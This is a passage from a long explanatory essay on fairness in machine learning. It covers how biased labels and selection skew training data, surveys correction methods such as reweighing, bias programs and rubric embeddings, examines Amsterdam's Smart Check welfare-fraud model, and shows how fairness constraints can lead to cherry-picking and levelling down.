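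The finding about missing people doesn't apply to selection bias as Favier and colleagues define it, because the experiment removed members of the disadvantaged group regardless of their label. This leaves the odds of a favourable label unchanged among those who remain. As with the student records, a model doesn't need data from a group if people with the same features have the same chances of a favourable label in both groups.

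The paper also suggests that when a fifth of a group's favourable labels are wrong, leaving the group out of the training data may be better than including it. The evidence is weak. Exclusion reduced the gap on six of the eight rows, but the reduction was clearly larger than its standard deviation only for marital status on Adult (13 points, with a standard deviation of 6).

### Data Bias Profiles

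The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, asks providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* points out that it leaves the method open. The paper proposes a Data Bias Profile, a summary of a dataset in three numbers:

- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's.
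- Proxy strength is the area under the curve from the table above.
- Separation difference is meant to detect label bias. It measures whether a model ranks people with favourable labels above people with unfavourable ones less reliably when the disadvantaged group is involved.

Separation difference is the average of two differences. The first is the ranking accuracy within the advantaged group minus that within the disadvantaged group. The second is how often the model ranks advantaged people with favourable labels above disadvantaged people with unfavourable ones, minus how often it ranks disadvantaged people with favourable labels above advantaged people with unfavourable ones. None of the three numbers requires unbiased labels.

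In the paper's tests, each measure rose when the experimenters added the bias it should detect and stayed fairly stable otherwise. The exception was the COMPAS dataset, where separation difference barely changed when they flipped labels.

The example of the 400 job applicants shows how separation difference can mislead. The table is for a hypothetical model that learns the recorded shares exactly from the features, with ties counted as half.

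| What happened to half of group 0's suitable people | No proxies | Perfect proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The records mislabel them | 0 | 0.19 |
| They are missing from the data | 0 | 0.16 |
| Past injustice made them unsuitable | 0 | 0.19 |

Without proxies, the measure does not detect the label bias at all. Mislabelling makes group 0's apparently unsuitable people harder to rank below suitable ones, which affects both comparisons equally but with opposite signs. With perfect proxies, the measure rises for wrong labels, but it rises nearly as much for missing people and exactly as much for historical bias. A practitioner who repaired labels because the value was high could therefore change correct ones.

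The paper acknowledges part of this problem, noting that it may be impossible to tell data bias apart from real differences between groups. It gives no thresholds for mild or severe bias, so the profile is mainly useful for comparing datasets.

The evidence that the profile can predict whether an intervention helps comes from two datasets. In Adult, with marital status as the attribute, proxies are strong, and removing the strongest one greatly reduced both the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap. Removing the strongest proxy made almost no difference in Folktables, where proxies are weak. These results support using proxy strength to decide whether to remove features, but the paper doesn't test whether the profile can guide the choice between other methods, such as reweighing and a parity constraint.

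### Writing down the bias instead of choosing a measure

In ProbLog4Fairness, a method by Adriaensen and colleagues, the user writes a short logic program that describes how the bias arose. The program might state, for example, that 10% of creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods are refused a loan. A neural network predicts the true label, and the program converts this prediction into the label that the biased process would have recorded. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the converted predictions and the actual records, rather than to optimise a fairness measure.

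For label bias, the conversion is the linear function from the earlier theory. If the network predicts that group 0's high scorers have a 0.8 chance of being suitable, and the program is set to treat half of suitable people as mislabelled, the converted prediction is 0.4. This matches the records, so the network learns the fair predictions, whereas a parity constraint would only have narrowed the set of possible predictions.

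The program also treats measurement and historical bias differently. For a mismeasured feature, it can convert recorded values into likely true ones during training. For historical bias, the network can learn from the data as they are, and the program then changes the features to what they would have been without the injustice when the model is used. The bank would then add 10 points to each score in group 0 and lend to people of whom only 30% would repay.

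Adriaensen and colleagues tested the method on a version of Baumann's simulator with simpler features. When the program contained the right bias rate, its results came close to those of a network trained on unbiased data for all three types of bias. The alternatives, which included massaging, leaving out the sensitive attribute, and adjusting predictions to reach parity, generally reduced the gap between groups but predicted less well. When the groups' true base rates differed, the alternatives wrongly removed the whole gap, while the bias program kept the part that reflected the true difference.

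The method worked best when the assumed rate equalled the actual one, 30% in this test, but small errors in the assumed rate did little harm. This may be because such errors can shift the predictions without changing the decisions. In the job applicant example, if the records mislabel half of group 0's suitable people and the program assumes a rate of 40%, it predicts 0.17 for low scorers and 0.67 for high scorers. The decisions at a threshold of 0.5 are still right, and they stay right for any assumed rate from 20% to just under 80%.

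The program can't safely learn the rate from the biased records alone, because different combinations of rates and predictions fit those records equally well. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore recommend using background knowledge or a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels.

They also tested the method on the school dataset, which contains both students' actual results and participants' guesses of them. The researchers who collected the guesses had primed the participants, which produced a bias against male students. The method predicted the actual results better than the other corrections did, but not as well as a network trained on those results. When evaluated against the guesses, the other corrections appeared to be better.

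Simpler programs, such as one that assumed people never wrongly expected a failing student to pass, did better than the full program. Only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, so estimates of how often people made this mistake may have been too noisy to help.

Rubric embeddings instead restrict the model's inputs. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, treating the admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by b points on average, and trained models on the altered scores.

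The usual approach converts application texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise their content. The embeddings predicted gender almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 99.6%. Removing names, pronouns and similar cues reduced the area only to 81.2%.

To measure the models' bias, Isley and colleagues changed the gender cues in each application and compared the predictions. They prove that when the label bias depends only on gender, the male-presenting version gains

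(gain without label bias) + 2b × (change in the predicted probability that the applicant is male)

In the data, the gain without label bias was −0.67 points, and the change in probability was 0.912. When b is 1, the same application therefore scores about 1.15 points higher if it appears to come from a man. When b is 2.5, almost no women were in the top 20%.

Isley and colleagues replaced the embeddings with 396 criteria developed with the admissions staff, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendation letters. A language model scored each application on these criteria. Changing the gender cues hardly affected the resulting predictions. At every level of bias, the 20% of applicants ranked highest by this method had better gender balance and higher true scores than the top 20% under any other method compared. As in other experiments with biased labels, the ordinary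 embeddings predicted the biased scores better than the criteria did, but the true scores worse.

One of the rejected alternatives averaged each applicant's predictions as a man and as a woman. This guarantees no bias in the gender-swap test, but it admitted fewer women than the rubric did, and the students it admitted were weaker. Without label bias, the original model had slightly favoured women, apparently because the embeddings missed relevant information that gender partly supplied, and averaging removed that advantage.

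The test favoured the rubric because the admissions staff who supplied its criteria also produced the scores used as ground truth. Label bias can also distort the weight a model gives to legitimate criteria. If women do more public service, biased labels may lead the model to undervalue it. And if the letters understate women's abilities, the rubric will reproduce that measurement bias, which the model can't correct without access to the applicant's gender.

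### Sorting by assumption

These methods don't fit easily into a classification by fairness measure. The same bias program can produce a parity gap of zero or a large one, depending on the true base rates. Rubric embeddings rest on the assumption that gender adds no information once the model has the expert criteria, which is a form of conditional independence. Jiang and Nachum's label correction can be classified by bias mechanism or by fairness measure, because it starts from a model of how a prejudiced assessor distorts labels but uses a fairness measure to find the weights.

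Sorting methods by what they assume about the bias would cover both those that optimise a fairness measure and those that don't. Reweighing would go under selection bias, and a parity constraint on the predictions would go under label bias with equal base rates. This would also separate methods for historical bias from methods for measurement bias. Sorting by measure could group them together, even though parity helps with one bias and forces trade-offs with the other.

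A practitioner has to know more to use a bias program than to use a parity constraint. A parity constraint requires a belief that base rates are equal, while a bias program requires an error rate for each group. Isley and colleagues object that corrections such as Jiang and Nachum's depend on strong assumptions about the labelling process that may not hold in practice.

The firm with the 400 job applicants could get much of the missing information by thoroughly reassessing just 50 random members of group 0. About 25 would be suitable, which is enough to estimate a mislabelling rate of 50% to within roughly 20 points. That is accurate enough to make the right decisions in this example. The firm could also tell label bias from historical bias, because under historical bias the reassessment would confirm the recorded labels.

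## Amsterdam's welfare model: reweighting tried in practice

Amsterdam used reweighting on a model it meant to use for real decisions. Caseworkers there read welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more faulty applications among those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

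The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the statistical analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story through the people involved.

### Training on past investigations

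Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, number of addresses and earlier benefit applications. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender and nationality and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also dropped age, after an advisory council that included welfare recipients objected to the project.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The data included only people whom a caseworker had already found suspicious. If caseworkers needed less evidence to suspect one group than another, the data would have selection bias.

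When the city tested its own caseworkers, it found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women more often than men. This hints that they investigated some groups on weaker grounds than others. If they did so with Dutch applicants, the training data would contain too many Dutch people whose applications were not worth investigating. Dutch applicants would then look safer than they were, and a model trained on the data would flag everyone else too often.

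Label bias was plausible too. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, and Lighthouse Reports points out that caseworkers may have been more likely to wrongly label non-Dutch people than Dutch people as worth investigating. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a university AI lab that the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such data could learn the caseworkers' mistakes. Either bias would make non-Dutch applicants look riskier in the records, so a higher recorded rate could not show which bias was present.

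### Four measures of the same model

In the earlier examples, a positive prediction benefited the person. Here it flags an application for investigation, so a false positive is a sound application that the model flags. The city wanted the false positive share, the percentage of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags, to be equal across groups. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that no group should bear more of that harm than another.

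Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with sound applications | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants were worse off on the last, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. The city rejected that measure on the grounds that it concerns the efficiency of the predictions more than the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

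The first row shows a parity gap of 18 points. The third row corresponds to equal opportunity, since a sound application is the favourable label here. Among people with sound applications, the model left 74% of Dutch applicants unflagged but only 56% of non-Dutch applicants.

The city's measure equals the third row multiplied by the share of the group with sound applications. Dividing the second row by the third gives that share, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the non-Dutch false positive share fell to 13.70%, the model would still flag 34% of non-Dutch people with sound applications, compared with 26% of Dutch people. The city could therefore meet its own definition of fairness while non-Dutch applicants with sound applications remained more likely to be flagged.

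The measure also changes with the mix of cases. If 93% of each group had sound applications, roughly what the caseworkers' flagging rate suggests, and the model's error rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag 24% of Dutch applicants and 41% of non-Dutch applicants. The non-Dutch share would be 70% higher than the Dutch share, compared with 29% higher in the table.

This makes the false positive share an awkward choice under the matching proposal, because both kinds of bias distort it. If some sound applications are missing from the data, the share of sound applications in the group changes, even though the third row stays the same. If caseworkers have wrongly labelled a sound application as worth investigating, a flag on it counts as correct. The measure does have a practical advantage, because the city could calculate it by rechecking only the people the model flagged.

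### Weights by nationality

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, in what it called a pre-pilot. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

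The city then reweighted the training data by nationality:

| Label in the training data | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | More weight | Less weight |
| Not worth investigating | Less weight | More weight |

Kamiran and Calders's reweighing moves the weights in the same directions when non-Western applicants have the higher recorded rate of cases worth investigating.

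On the pre-pilot data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

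The city had not tried to correct any other disparity, and the bias against men remained. Full-time parents with sound applications were already more likely to be flagged than others with sound applications, and the reweighting widened this gap. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

Because Smart Check did not use nationality as a feature, reweighting could lower non-Western applicants' scores only by changing how much features such as assets or previous benefits affected everyone's scores. If parents tended to share the features that raised scores more after reweighting, their scores would rise too. This is a likely explanation for the side effect, but nobody has tested it.

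The gap in the last measure, the share of flags that were mistaken, also grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed when the groups' true rates differ. Except in special cases, the groups cannot be equal on all the measures at once, but two gaps can still shrink together, and a perfectly accurate model would have no gap in either the third or the fourth row.

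In Amsterdam the trade-off arose because the original model flagged non-Dutch applicants more readily than Dutch applicants, but its flags on non-Dutch applicants were also more often right. A correction that makes the model less ready to flag non-Dutch applicants tends to drop the weakest cases against them first, so the remaining flags are right even more often.

### The pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on incoming applications in 2023, from April to August by its own account and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, draws on the city's evaluation. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Applicants could refuse to have the model process their data, but none did, so refusals cannot have skewed the results.

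This time the bias was reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model's performance had deteriorated since the earlier tests. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to identify applications worth investigating.

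In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

The city's own account is more favourable. According to a project overview on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Çapkurt likewise reports that the city considered the model better at selecting cases than the manual process but could not rule out bias "with certainty".

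The city and the journalists may have counted different things. The journalists analysed the model's flags. Before a flagged case was investigated, a member of staff went through a checklist and decided whether to pass it on. If the city instead counted the cases that staff passed on, it would have found fewer false positives. It is unclear from either account whether this explains the disagreement.

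Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that by stopping it, the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### What the weights could correct

Reweighing is the right kind of correction if selection bias created the difference between the groups. In the published figures, 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants count as worth investigating, so the odds are 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Reweighing treats that whole ratio as bias and removes it from the training labels. If caseworkers had produced all of it by investigating Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, this would be appropriate. (The city's weights compared Western and non-Western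 nationalities, for which the ratio would differ.)

If part of the difference was real, reweighing would overcorrect. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues simulated this case with correct labels in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026). In one of their settings, a medical condition affected 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority. They trained logistic regressions on 3,000 simulated datasets, with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights.

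The weights reduced the difference between the two groups' rates of missed cases, but about three quarters of the reduction came from missing more cases in the minority group, where the miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy barely changed, so someone who checked only accuracy would not have noticed this.

Ionescu and colleagues explain that reweighting affects small groups most because the weights pull both groups towards the overall rate, which is closer to the larger group's rate.

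Missed cases are the main harm in medicine, but in a fraud check a missed case is someone who avoids an investigation, and the harm falls on the group whose sound applications are flagged. The weights raise the scores of the group with the lower recorded rate, so the model flags more of that group's sound applications. An overcorrection in Amsterdam would therefore have harmed Western applicants.

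Label bias would have needed a different remedy. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled some non-Western applicants as worth investigating, the weights would have equalised the recorded rates without correcting any labels. As with the 400 job applicants under label bias, some scores within a group could then have been too high and others too low. The pre-pilot might not have revealed this, because city staff again decided which flags were justified. If they had the same prejudices as earlier caseworkers, some wrongful flags on non-Western applicants would have counted as correct.

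The weights also could not correct the overall level of the scores, since Kamiran and Calders's method preserves the rate of each label. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of real applications were worth investigating, and that selection depended only on the label. The odds in the training data would then be about 13 times too high. A score of 0.56 would correspond to about a 9% true chance that an application was worth investigating, and the city would have had to raise the threshold to 0.94 to flag only people with a true chance of at least 56%.

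Lighthouse Reports similarly concludes that the threshold was too low for the pilot, and says that the city could easily have raised it. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, but might also have changed the bias. If one group has more people with middling scores and the other has more with very high scores, the group with more wrongful flags can change as the threshold rises.

Selection in Amsterdam also depended on the features, which violates an assumption of the theory behind reweighing. An applicant with an ordinary-looking file would have entered the training data only if something else had seemed wrong, perhaps a contradiction in the documents. Ordinary files in the training data would then be riskier than ordinary files in general, and the model would overestimate their risk in the pilot. Weights based on nationality and label cannot correct this, because an ordinary file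 and an unusual one get the same weight if they share a nationality and label.

### Possible causes of the reversal

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Overcorrection is an obvious possible cause, and it can occur without any change in the data. When Ionescu and colleagues used a decision tree in the same setting, the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases went from 0.3 points before reweighing to 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterwards.

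But overcorrection alone does not explain the Amsterdam results well. On the pre-pilot data, the reweighting had nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants without reversing it. It had also left the bias against men in place, yet that bias also reversed in the pilot. Something besides the weights must have differed between the test and the pilot, even if only by chance.

The change in the share of sound applications is not enough to explain the result either. Suppose the city had equalised the false positive share on data like those in the table, with the model flagging 26% of Dutch and 34% of non-Dutch people with sound applications. If nearly everyone in the pilot had a sound application and these error rates stayed the same, non-Dutch applicants would have had more wrongful flags, but the pilot found more among Dutch applicants.

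The applicants may have changed between the pre-pilot, which used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and the pilot, which took place more than a year later. If the people applying in 2023 had different assets or benefit histories, the model could have made different mistakes.

The people judging the flags may also have worked differently. Çapkurt describes a checklist of six questions that staff used during the pilot. The questions covered whether the model's three most important data points gave a clear sign of irregularity, and the applicant's residence status. If residence status gave staff an additional reason to uphold flags on non-Dutch applicants, fewer of those flags would have counted as wrong. Dutch applicants would then have appeared to be treated worse even if the model's behaviour had not changed. Similar leniency towards Dutch applicants could explain why caseworkers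 seemed to flag them wrongly more often in the old process.

Chance could also explain the gap, since the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, which is 22% more. That difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, and a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time if the model treated men and women alike. With figures like these, the city's verdict of "inconclusive" would be reasonable, although it would not show that the model was fair.

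The journalists' data do not show which of these explanations is correct. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and the figures it returned for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain.

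The totals also cover only one characteristic at a time. Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by migration background might still leave women with a migration background worse off. Separate totals for women and for non-Dutch applicants cannot show whether this happened.

A better test would have used a random sample of the pilot applications, including ones the model had not flagged. Several reviewers could have judged each application without seeing the score or the applicant's name and nationality. Running both the original and the reweighted model on that sample would have separated the effect of the weights from the effect of new applicants. Comparing the reviewers' judgements with the staff's would have shown whether the checklist affected the results.

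## A college admissions example: meeting a fairness measure by choosing worse candidates

Biased records caused most of the problems in the earlier simulations, and probably some of those in Amsterdam. But optimising a fairness measure can also lead to bad decisions when every label is right and nobody is missing from the data. Many sets of decisions can satisfy the same measure, and the easiest to reach may involve rejecting good candidates from a group while accepting worse ones from the same group. Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, call this cherry-picking.

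By their definition, a model cherry-picks if it can accept one person while rejecting another from the same group who has a higher chance of a favourable label. Choosing a weaker candidate from a different group doesn't count, because an organisation may have a good reason for it, such as making up for past discrimination.

The survey *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) had already described a deliberate version of this problem, a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in which an organisation selects less qualified members of a protected group to give the group a bad track record. Favier and Calders show that the same selection can happen without bad intent, because a program searches for the best score under a fairness constraint.

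### The college's options

In the paper's example, a college uses a model to predict whether applicants will succeed or drop out. The model's precision, the share of admitted applicants who succeed, is lower for men than for women, so the model is stricter with women. The law requires similar precision for both. The college refuses to turn away any of the men, and its overworked staff want as few extra students as possible.

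Suppose men's precision stays at 0.70. The college currently admits 50 women, of whom 45 will succeed, a precision of 0.90. It can lower this to 0.70 by admitting either 50 more women with a 50% chance of success each or 20 more with a 20% chance each. Suppose the college scores its admissions by adding 1 for each success and subtracting 0.8 for each admission.

| Women admitted | Expected successes | Precision | Value to the college |
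|---|---|---|---|
| The current 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 5 |
| 50 more with a 50% chance | 70 | 0.70 | −10 |
| 20 more with a 20% chance | 49 | 0.70 | −7 |
| None | 0 | – | 0 |

Compared with the current policy, the college loses 15 by admitting the stronger women and 12 by admitting the weaker ones. A program that compared only these two options would choose the weaker women. Most of them would drop out, and anyone at the college who already thought women were poor students would feel vindicated.

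The last row is better still for the college. At a precision of 0.70, the college loses an average of 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.1 per woman admitted, so it does best by admitting none. Favier and Calders find the same result whenever the cost of an admission exceeds the required precision. Cherry-picking is the best choice here only if something else, such as a promise to the 50 women already chosen, rules out rejecting everyone. If an admission cost 0.6 instead of 0.80, the honest option would be worth 10 and the cherry-picking option 7.

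The example also relies on a double standard. At a cost of 0.8, the admitted men, too, are worth less than they cost, so a college that applied the same cost to men would admit fewer of them. The college in the example doesn't, because it values men's places for other reasons.

### Dividing a cake

Favier and Calders analyse the problem with the mathematics of dividing a cake between players who value different parts of it. The applicants are the cake, the two labels are the players, and any classifier is a way of dividing the applicants between them. One player receives the accepted applicants and values the successes among them, while the other receives the rejected applicants and values the failures.

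By a known theorem, if neither player can gain without the other losing, the cut must be a threshold on the chance of success. Favier and Calders apply this within each group. If every applicant has some chance of succeeding and some chance of failing, a model avoids cherry-picking exactly when no other cut of the group would give both players more.

The college's second option fails this test. Of the 20 weaker women, 4 would succeed and 16 would fail. If the college replaced them with 14 of the women who have a 50% chance of success, 7 would succeed and 7 would fail. Both players would gain, but precision would rise to 52/64, or 0.81, which would break the equal-precision constraint.

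### Measures for which thresholds are enough

Demographic parity and equal opportunity don't have this problem. If the college had to admit a fixed number of women, it could swap any weaker woman for a stronger rejected one without changing the admission rate. Under equal opportunity, the 20 weaker women would contribute 4 successes, and so would 8 women with a 50% chance of success, so the college could keep the same true positive rate with 12 fewer admissions.

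*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) proved that the best rule under constraints of this kind sets a separate threshold for each group. The proof assumes a simple utility like the college's, where each success adds a fixed amount and each acceptance subtracts a fixed amount. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) studied the case where unfairness is a penalty to trade off against errors rather than a strict limit.

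For demographic parity, the thresholds have an explicit form, which *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) restates. If accuracy is the goal, they are

1/2 + λ/(2π₁) for group 1 and 1/2 − λ/(2π₀) for group 0

where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population and λ depends on how small the parity gap has to be. If group 0 makes up a fifth of the population and λ is 0.08, the thresholds are 0.55 for group 1 and 0.30 for group 0. The smaller group's threshold moves further because changing it affects fewer people.

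Favier and Calders extend these results to any way of scoring a model that never penalises it for getting more of both labels right. Let c₁ be the share of a group that the model correctly accepts, c₀ the share it correctly rejects, and b₀ the share with an unfavourable label. Then

acceptance rate = c₁ + b₀ − c₀

precision = c₁ / (c₁ + b₀ − c₀)

The acceptance rate rises with c₁ and falls with c₀, so a model can improve both without changing its acceptance rate. Favier and Calders prove that whenever a measure rises with one of c₁ and c₀ and falls with the other, or depends on only one of them, at least one of the best models doesn't cherry-pick. This covers equal opportunity, because the true positive rate doesn't depend on c₀. Precision rises with both, so it has no such guarantee.

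For measures that rise with both, they prove that cherry-picking is unavoidable for some pair of groups and some way of scoring models, unless the measure has the same value for every model that doesn't cherry-pick. But they construct both the groups and the scoring for this purpose, so the proof is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

### When the best candidates are the ones to reject

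*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) had already reported cherry-picking under equal precision without a double standard. The paper simulates a bank that gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 from each default. Without a constraint, the bank lends to everyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying. The average chance is 39% in the disadvantaged group and 60% in the other group. The disadvantaged group is ten times as large as the other.

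When precision is equal across groups, the bank makes the most money if 56% of borrowers in each group repay. In the disadvantaged group, it lends to people with at least a 37% chance of repaying. In the smaller group, it lends to everyone with a chance of up to 84% and refuses the safest borrowers.

If the bank lends to everyone in the smaller group, 60% repay. Turning away risky borrowers would raise that figure, so to lower it to 56% while making as many loans as possible, the bank has to turn away the borrowers most likely to repay. Baumann and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the shared precision is below a group's average chance of repaying. When they made the two groups equal in size, the bank chose a shared precision of 60% and ordinary thresholds of 0.44 and 0.08, so group size alone can determine whether the bank gains by turning those borrowers away.

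In their test on the COMPAS records, equal precision never required them to release the riskiest people and detain safer ones, but the results could still be harsh. When they counted releasing a future reoffender as ten times worse than detaining someone harmless, the best single threshold for detention was a 15% risk. Requiring equal precision raised the threshold to 27% for white defendants and lowered it to 5% for everyone else, which meant detaining almost all non-white defendants.

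In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extend the analysis to measures of how much people benefit from decisions. They simulate decisions whose effects resemble those of a drug that helps sick patients and harms healthy ones by the same amount. In the medical version, a hospital gains 1 for treating a sick patient, loses 0.5 for treating a healthy one, and wants the average benefit to be similar in two groups. For most levels of fairness, in one group the best rule withholds treatment from the patients most likely to be sick.

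This happens because the hospital reduces that group's benefit in the way that loses the least utility. Treating someone who is certainly healthy lowers the hospital's utility by 0.5 and the group's benefit by 1. Once the hospital treats the whole group, it can reduce the benefit further only by withholding treatment. Withholding it from someone who is certainly sick lowers utility by 1 and the benefit by 1, while withholding it from a patient with a 70% chance of being sick lowers utility by 0.55 but the benefit by only 0.4. Wilms and Heitz prove that demographic parity never leads to such a rule, at any level of fairness.

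Equalized odds can also require cherry-picking. Favier and Calders credit Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) with showing that cherry-picking is unavoidable unless the two groups' ROC curves intersect. A group's ROC curve plots the true and false positive rates at each threshold.

Take the 400 job applicants again, with correct labels, but suppose the test is less informative for group 0. In that group, 40% of low scorers and 60% of high scorers are suitable, compared with 20% and 80% in group 1. Hiring all the high scorers accepts 80% of suitable people and 20% of unsuitable people in group 1, but 60% and 40% in group 0. No rule for group 0 can match group 1's rates. The most accurate way to equalise them is to reject a third of group 1's high scorers and hire a third of its low scorers. (Blum and Stangl's theorem about equalized odds avoids this problem by assuming that the ideal classifier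 is equally accurate in both groups.)

### Levelling down

That correction helps nobody in group 0, because the firm makes the same decisions about them as before. In group 1, it hires 20 fewer suitable people and 20 more unsuitable ones. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that making a model perform equally well for different groups will often involve levelling down, and that researchers have not shown this to be acceptable. Someone who cares only about equality would rather everyone be equally badly off than have some people better off than others. I doubt many people who apply fairness methods hold that view, but minimising only the gap between groups puts it into practice.

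Levelling down can happen without cherry-picking. As in the toy example from Saini and colleagues, a firm can shrink its parity gap just by accepting fewer people from the better-off group. If it rejects the weakest of them, the order within the group stays intact. This can't happen if the firm has a fixed number of jobs to fill, because each person it rejects makes room for someone else.

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) provide examples with real data in *Reranking individuals*. They trained neural networks on five datasets and applied seven fairness methods with default settings. The table shows some of their results on Adult, the census income dataset. The last column gives the share of all pairs of women whose order differs from the untreated model's. It is calculated from the paper's rank correlations, ignoring ties.

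| Method | Parity gap | Predicted high income | Accuracy | Pairs of women reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 26.0 points | 24.7% | 80.6% | – |
| Learned fair representations | 0.5 points | 0.5% | 76.6% | 50% |
| Disparate impact remover | 16.4 points | 17.4% | 82.5% | 14% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 9.0 points | 16.1% | 82.0% | 11% |
| Reject option classification | 5.5 points | 39.3% | 72.8% | 0% |
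| Group thresholds | 0.5 points | 16.7% | 79.3% | 0% |

On the Adult dataset, learned fair representations closed the parity gap by rejecting almost everyone. The parity gap and accuracy would not have revealed this problem, because only 23.9% of people in the dataset have a high income, so a model that rejects everyone is 76.1% accurate. On a Dutch census dataset, the method closed the gap by accepting everyone.

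Reject option classification and group thresholds both aimed for demographic parity, but one accepted more than twice as many people as the other. Goethals and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods at the acceptance rate an organisation will use. They suggest judging a method by how well it ranks the people in each group, since the organisation can still change the thresholds.

### Who moves up and down within a group

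A reversed pair isn't necessarily cherry-picking, because the new order may be better. Goethals and colleagues checked this by measuring the area under the ROC curve within each group. They tested 20 combinations of five datasets and four methods that change the data or the training. In 11 of the 20, the method ranked people less accurately within both groups than the untreated model did, although in three of those 11 the loss was tiny (at most 0.006). The method ranked people more accurately within both groups in only three of the 20. In the worst case, a method almost completely reversed the ranking of law students by their chance of passing the bar exam.

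These figures are the best available evidence of how often fairness methods choose worse candidates within a group. However, the methods may not have caused all the reversals, because neural networks trained from different starting points will rank people somewhat differently even without a fairness method. The comparison also assumes that the recorded labels are right.

The disparate impact remover is designed to preserve the order within each group. It does so when it alters the features, but the network trained on the altered features still reversed the order of 14% of the pairs of women in the Adult dataset.

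Rank correlations can also miss the problem. One of the methods enforces equalized odds by changing a trained model's decisions. It calculates how many decisions to change in each group and then picks the people at random, regardless of their scores. The scores don't change, so the rank correlation is perfect. Yet a man with an excellent score can lose his place while a man with a lower score keeps his, and a second run might change different people's decisions.

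Nobody seems to have measured how often cherry-picking occurs in systems that organisations use. Favier and Calders expect it to be fairly common because data on marginalised groups are often poor, but they acknowledge that measuring it would require almost perfect knowledge of people's true chances.

### Testing the remedies

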